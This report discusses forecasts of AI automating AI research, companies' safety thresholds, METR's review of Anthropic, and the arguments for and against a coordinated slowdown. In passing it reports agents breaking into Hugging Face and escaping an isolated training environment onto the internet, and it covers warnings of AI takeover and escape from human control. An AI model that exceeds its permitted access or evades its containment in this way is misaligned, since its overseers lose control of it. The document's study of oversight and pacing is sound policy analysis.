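In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose "co-improvement", in which developers aim for AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. Developers would build benchmarks and training data for the skills a research partner needs, such as helping to choose a problem, plan an experiment or work out why it failed. People would take part in every step, including the safety work, and would learn from the AI as it improved.

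Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, claim that having people and AI do research together would be both faster and safer than full automation. They argue that AI isn't yet ready to do research alone, and that people and AI are good at different things. They offer no experiment to support this, and the evidence since then is mixed. When Anthropic's researchers had chosen a good next step, Claude models rarely suggested a better one. But when Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea, the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction. People may therefore contribute most to work that has no clear score, which includes much of alignment.

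Even if co-improvement is faster today, it will become slower relative to full automation as AI improves. Suppose AI needs ten weeks for its part of the work on a new model and people need two for theirs. If AI could do the people's part in almost no time, removing people would cut the total from twelve weeks to ten. Once AI works ten times faster, removing them would cut it from three weeks to one. A company that kept its researchers involved would then produce one model in the time a fully automated rival produced three. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and they think co-improvement would also eventually lead to a system that can improve itself. They hope to gain more opportunities to steer the process before then.

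Those opportunities do little good if people approve whatever the AI recommends. Conitzer compares people in this position to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers will find it even harder to overrule a system that knows more than they do about its own successor. Researchers would also need enough time to form a view. If a new model were released every three weeks, a one-month safety evaluation would finish after the next model was already in use.

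## How fast do forecasters expect it to go?

Several well-known forecasters now expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Others expect this to take years longer. Some of the disagreement in headlines comes from forecasts about different events. An AI that could replace a company's programmers may arrive well before one that could replace its researchers, so the same person could predict 2027 for the first and 2030 for the second without contradiction.

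### What each forecast predicts

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. This group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. It uses three milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
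- A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The first two definitions describe what a company would choose if it had to, so an automated coder could exist while every engineer still had a job. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. An AI system would count as an automated coder only if a company were willing to give up all of its engineers to keep it.

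Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, sees about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five (Schlak 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Clune co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such systems, which gives him a reason to sound optimistic and makes his low two-year estimate more notable.

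OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but has not given a probability of meeting it. According to the Associated Press, the company has also said it doesn't follow that "rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", so it could reach its target and still choose not to let the system build a successor. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but this is hard to grade because, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out, the term might refer to either the start or the middle of a range of abilities.

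The table sorts recent forecasts by event. The AI Futures dates come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The blogger Zvi gives his own view in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and Rodriguez reports Buck Shlegeris's view.

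| Event | Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | August | 50% by November 2027 |
| Automated coder | Halstead | August | 50% by January 2029 |
| Automated coder | Lifland | August | 50% by January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures | November | Likely in 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Zvi | November | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures | November | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
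| Self-improving AI | Clune | July | 10% by mid-2028, 50% by mid-2031 |
| Superintelligence | Shlegeris | November | About one in three within a year |

The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. For example, if an event has a 60% chance of happening in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, the overall chance is 42%. There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. In August, Lifland thought there was a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

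### From today's uplift to a date

In August, Lifland and colleagues preferred a simple method for predicting when the automated coder will arrive. They start with the uplift for a company's software engineers and subtract 1 to get the part due to AI. They assume this part doubles at a steady rate and calculate when it will be large enough.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift due to AI, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The part due to AI is the uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. His overall median is six months earlier because he also uses other methods and evidence.

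The present uplift is the hardest of these numbers to measure. METR's follow-up trial with developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in the spring. The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. The table shows how the date changes if everything else stays the same.

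| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

These dates are only two years apart, even though the starting estimates differ widely, because the method assumes that uplift keeps doubling at a steady rate. If uplift instead levelled off at 10 because people still had to review the code, an automated coder would never arrive.

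Before August the group relied on METR's time horizon. To get a date from it, they had to decide what length of task an automated coder must be able to do. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It was one reason his median moved in April from late 2029 to mid-2028.

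### What METR's assessment changed

METR's estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland then moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

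| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| An extrapolation of how much each point on Epoch's capability index helps research | July or December 2027 |
| An extrapolation of the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
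| An extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on the same year of data from one company. The earliest date also depends on a generous assumption, since in the typical simulation behind it, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Claude models rarely beat researchers who had chosen well. Newer internal models may be better, and Anthropic's researchers may be well above the median, but these possibilities aren't enough to support the assumption.

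The straight-line method is harder to dismiss because it assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace rather than speed up further. It also assumes that taste improves in step with general capability. The group published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors, though it thinks they are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress:

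1. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If both used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Research on algorithms needs people and experimental compute. If the two matter equally, people must work faster by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
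3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten.

Her estimate is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But if AI accounts for a speed-up of only 1.7, and algorithms and compute contribute equally, the first two steps give about 6. The match therefore depends on the third step, which is the least certain.

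Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez starts such an extrapolation from Anthropic's past year, in which the company made two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace keeps doubling, the next two years of progress take six months, the two after that take three months, and the two after that take six weeks, so all the later steps together would fit into a single year. But if the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next year brings only two more years of progress. METR has measured one doubling, which a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could also have produced.

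Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Tom Davidson reaches superintelligence in around a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. Even assuming AI has already automated AI research, Forethought put the chance of that at about 50%.

According to Rodriguez, Ryan Greenblatt calls METR's assessment a big update towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks after the assessment came out, and Zvi summarises his view as very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

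Zvi made only minor changes to his own forecast. He thinks people who were surprised should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, because a small change in how fast an exponential process accelerates can move the date a lot. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

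### How earlier forecasts turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the numerical predictions in their scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

The results behind the average vary widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the intended pace, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in an erroneous graph the forecasters had published.

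In *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In February they also judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, if METR's estimate is right, the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario, even though AI capability had fallen behind it. Either AI became useful to researchers at a lower level of capability than the group expected, or METR's estimate is too high.

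Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports the idea that AI became useful earlier than expected. Its author had thought progress would be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but came to expect it to be considerably faster. One reason was that models could do much longer software tasks when the results were easy to check. The author had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long.

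Forecasts have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. After seeing 2025 fall short of the fast scenario, he underestimated progress in the following year.

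A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the rapid growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. Anthropic's results look like evidence against this, but the industry's public scores have kept rising at about the same rate since 2024. Forecasters who expected no acceleration in 2026 were therefore more wrong about Anthropic than about the industry's released models.

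Future forecasts may be harder to grade. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam gives the most detailed reply to forecasts of short timelines. He estimates that AI completes 80% of real research tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Naam calculates that the task length in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

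Some gap makes sense because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. But that still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks AI can complete grew as fast as that of benchmark tasks, doubling every four months, real work would stay about 20 months behind the benchmark. If it grew half as fast, the delay would keep growing. Naam's strongest point is therefore that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew slowly from June to October, but four months is a short period. The agents also improved quickly on longer tasks at lower success rates, which may be good enough when people can discard the failures.

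The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to time horizons before most of this evidence existed. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care that went into METR's 107 tasks but rejects the premise that human working time measures difficulty for an AI. One task, a payment-processing program, takes experts almost 24 hours and comes with a 3,000-word specification. At work, much of the difficulty is in writing such a specification. Models have since become far better at long coding tasks, so the objection is no longer evidence that they can't do the work. It still applies to forecasts that equate a year-long benchmark task with a year of research.

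Zitong Yang, who finished a doctorate on self-improving AI in March, told Schlak that the loop may stop after one turn if an AI can't tell whether its new idea is good. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that efforts to have AI models train and improve new systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The AI Futures forecasts put only a short gap between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. Yang's and Thickstun's points are reasons to expect a longer one, though coding and testing could still get much faster.

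Analysts also disagree about why progress sped up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute wasn't the cause, but companies also spend on staff, data and running agents. If those inputs explain most of the acceleration, progress should slow when spending does, and extrapolating from the past year would give dates that are too early.

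The two sides also use data from different companies. The AI Futures group relies heavily on Anthropic's figures, while Naam uses those of OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published comparable detail. Georgetown's *When AI Builds AI* warned in January 2026 that policymakers depended too much on what companies chose to disclose, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. Forecasters depend on those disclosures too, and outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic is ahead in automating research or its tasks are easier to score.

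OpenAI's next figures could help test these forecasts. If the length of tasks its agents can complete 80% of the time doubles every four months, it will rise from 16 minutes to about two hours within a year. If it is still under half an hour by then, the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be much harder to defend.

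## How do companies and governments track the loop, and could they slow it?

Governments that want to oversee the loop depend, as forecasters do, on data that companies choose to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that defines when AI's help with AI research becomes dangerous and what the company should then do. Anthropic now says it has reached that point, and it alone decides how to respond.

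### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models. In Cotra's paraphrase of the version that took effect in July 2026, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" means that Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input.

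OpenAI described the loop in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, writing of a system that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*). The April 2025 version has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two, one for AI that speeds up research and one for AI that can do all of it.

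| Company and level | Threshold | What it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the old rate, plausibly because of AI | Protection against the most capable hackers, and monitoring of the company's own AI development |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model is a superhuman researcher, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
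| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety review |

A company that doubled its pace because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's first one, which gives no number. But it would be far below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires progress five times as fast. OpenAI's High level describes an assistant and doesn't mention pace. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI said it had built by September resembles that assistant, although it still needs help with many tasks shorter than a day.

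Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt. Anthropic had a similar commitment until February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped it. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new version as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic still intends to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and board, among others, can veto big advances in capability. The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

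Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, cited the dropped commitment when he publicly criticized Anthropic. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had been costly for the company, such as delaying Mythos and supporting export controls on chips. The blogger thezvi accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these decisions had a substantial cost. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't show when it would stop.

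### How Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", the same as in February. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less sure of this rating, partly because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. It could therefore no longer cite tasks that Claude failed as evidence of low risk. Instead, it had to estimate how fast its research was going, which is much harder, and it concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace.

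METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant to warn of later models. A harmless model could still help researchers build a dangerous one sooner.

But this warning reached the public late. METR's review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the period it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken more than seven months. It had also finished training two more internal models.

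Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it has to file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. On 6 November, Cotra quoted a statement from that week's filing that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold. She read METR's report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already met it.

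Rodriguez reports that in a later filing Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. That statement fits METR's measurements. Companies have a reason to overstate risks in an S-1, because investors can sue over omitted risks, but Anthropic had more reason to avoid this statement than to make it, since it draws attention to safety measures the company had planned to have in place by then.

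Those measures include security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers, including governments, and monitoring of everything in Anthropic's AI development. According to Rodriguez, the company has said only that it is evaluating what crossing the threshold means. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, in his post of 5 November reproduced by ETV Bharat, promised a report "in the coming weeks" on how well the company is complying with its policy and what new safety and security steps it is taking.

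### What outsiders would need to measure

Sarma and colleagues found that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements to their models come from AI's ideas.

Measures of how much research work AI does depend heavily on definitions. In its letter to the prime minister, AISI cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August. According to Inc. Russia, AISI also wrote in the letter that AI was substantially involved in more than 90% of the work. Unless regulators set the definition, a company could choose whichever number suited it.

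Computing power is easier to audit because companies already track it, but it measures AI's effort rather than its results. The origin of ideas is the best indicator of whether the company still needs its researchers, but it is also the hardest to record. If a researcher and an agent work out an idea together, there may be no clear way to divide the credit.

AISI's letter helps fill a gap in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the loop's strength, which left out growth in spending on AI agents because they had no figures for it. According to the letter, OpenAI's agents cost about twice as much in September as its researchers' pay. This comparison values the agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers and leaves out pay in shares, so the true ratio is probably lower. But spending on agents is now clearly too large to leave out of such an estimate.

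Outsiders also need to know whether people can still supervise the work. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests measuring "how long it takes for human engineers to notice a problem" and recognise how serious it is, according to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*. A company could measure this by planting known faults in agents' code and timing how long engineers take to find them. If they took longer every quarter, outsiders would know that review was falling behind, even if the company still required a person to approve every change.

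All these measurements would have to cover models the public can't use. AISI warns that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some. Anthropic, for example, has no plans to release its Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not cover such models, even though they can do much of the research that speeds up the loop.

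Governments mostly have to ask companies for access to their models. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that Anthropic had not shared Mythos 5.1 with security bodies outside the United States, including AISI. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring frontier models, on openness about automated research and on managing the risks, but companies will be free to ignore them.

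### Pausing alone

Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step but won't slow down unless others do too, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

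Companies have paused some work on their own when something went wrong. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI quarantined the models' weights and delayed related training runs. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent got onto the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and the company paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it improved its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

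These pauses show that companies can interrupt training to fix a specific fault. It is less clear how much the pauses slowed research. OpenAI's researchers were still using agents heavily in mid-October, and by November the company had GPT-6.2 Astra. Either the September pause was short or it left much of the research untouched, and people outside the company could not check which.

A pause benefits the companies that don't join it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models about every four to six weeks. At that rate, a two-week pause delays a company by between a third and a half of a release cycle. thezvi interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company's core business plan is to automate its own research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

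Pausing would also have a large direct cost. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, or about $1.4 billion a week, whether or not it trains anything. A pause in research wouldn't waste all of that, because the same chips could serve paying customers. Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, enough to cover the year's commitments almost twice. It could afford a pause of a few months, so competition is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

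### Keeping models away from rivals

A developer can also try to stop other companies from using its models to catch up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. Developers can check customers' requests for violations, but code that trains a hospital's small model looks much like code that trains a competitor's large one. A stricter ban would therefore block a lot of legitimate work, and a determined rival could switch to open-weight models, which were only four to seven months behind in AISI's security tests.

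Such limits also don't restrict the developer's own research. They might slow the industry as a whole if they kept less advanced companies from speeding up. But the company with the best model would keep its loop running and probably extend its lead, so I doubt competitors would accept this as a way to slow down.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Altman has said OpenAI will match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

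Some earlier reviewers had much less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The researchers expect different terms in future.

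Outside reviewers can improve what a company publishes. METR criticised Anthropic's February report on automated research, then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. Outside reviewers working on site could also notice faults that staff miss. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in some contractors' conversations. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed earlier. That makes me doubt that a company can monitor all of its AI development without outside help.

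Evaluators could make a slowdown easier to trust, for example by confirming that a company has stopped a training run, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. They are a small burden compared with a pause, mainly requiring staff time and creating a risk that secrets leak. A company could undermine the arrangement by withholding documents, redacting the findings or ending access. Mother Jones notes that access still depends on company policy, which gives METR far less independence than a bank examiner has.

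The US government could require access but has so far relied on voluntary agreements. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a non-binding accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi adds that lawmakers should want to see METR's full report. If lawmakers kept the report confidential, they could examine the redacted evidence without giving Anthropic's competitors the "roadmap" that McCandlish worries about.

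### The case against slowing down

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. His administration has encouraged companies to police themselves.

Some opponents question the companies' motives. David Sacks, the administration's former top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Gary Marcus told reporters that talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". Hindustan Times suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but concluded that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere.

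Nvidia has an interest too, since it sells the chips. Anthropic's public August report is better evidence on the marketing charge. A company that wanted to impress investors with its acceleration would have exaggerated it, but METR found that the report understated it. This doesn't rule out the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit it.

A stronger argument against slowing down is that the danger has not yet appeared. According to The Korea Times, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems show early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not enough to do so. METR also rated the risk from Anthropic's July models as low. A slowdown would delay benefits such as new medicines, and countries that refused to join it could overtake those that joined.

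However, a low risk from July's models is weak evidence about models a year later, especially if progress has doubled. Stronger security and a working inspection system also take a long time to build, so governments that wait for clear evidence of danger might have no way to slow down when they decide to. This is a good reason to develop the means of slowing down now, even for someone who would not use them yet.

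### What a joint pause would have to verify

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A month earlier, Anthropic had proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". Daily Sabah reports that many consider Anthropic's condition nearly impossible to meet soon.

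The condition matters because a company could gain a large advantage by cheating. If every company stopped for a year but one secretly kept up Anthropic's present pace, that company would gain on the others by as much progress as used to take two years. No company or government is likely to accept that risk without good evidence that the others have stopped.

Large training runs are the easiest to check because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and a data centre that big is hard to hide. But to tell whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers or running research agents, inspectors would need access to the operator's records or to the machines themselves. Small experiments are much harder to find, and Karpathy's agent could run a hundred a night on a single GPU.

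A ban on large training runs alone would delay new models but might not reduce progress for long. Suppose it lasted a year, while algorithms became three times as efficient and companies bought enough chips to make the next run four times as large. The first run after the ban would be equivalent to using 12 times the computing power of the last run before it. By the relationship Cunningham and colleagues used, that would add about 16 points to Epoch's capability index, slightly more than the industry normally gains in a year. Safety researchers would have an extra year to prepare, but they would then face the whole year's progress in one model.

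If companies also stopped adding chips, the jump would fall to about seven points. To remove the rest, they would have to stop improving their algorithms as well, and only people inside each company could verify that.

Amodei is asking companies to slow down, not stop. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote, if they slow down. To return to its pace before October 2025, Anthropic might have to limit how much of its research Claude does, because METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Evaluators could check such a limit using the company's records of agent use, but every company would need these checks, including those in China.
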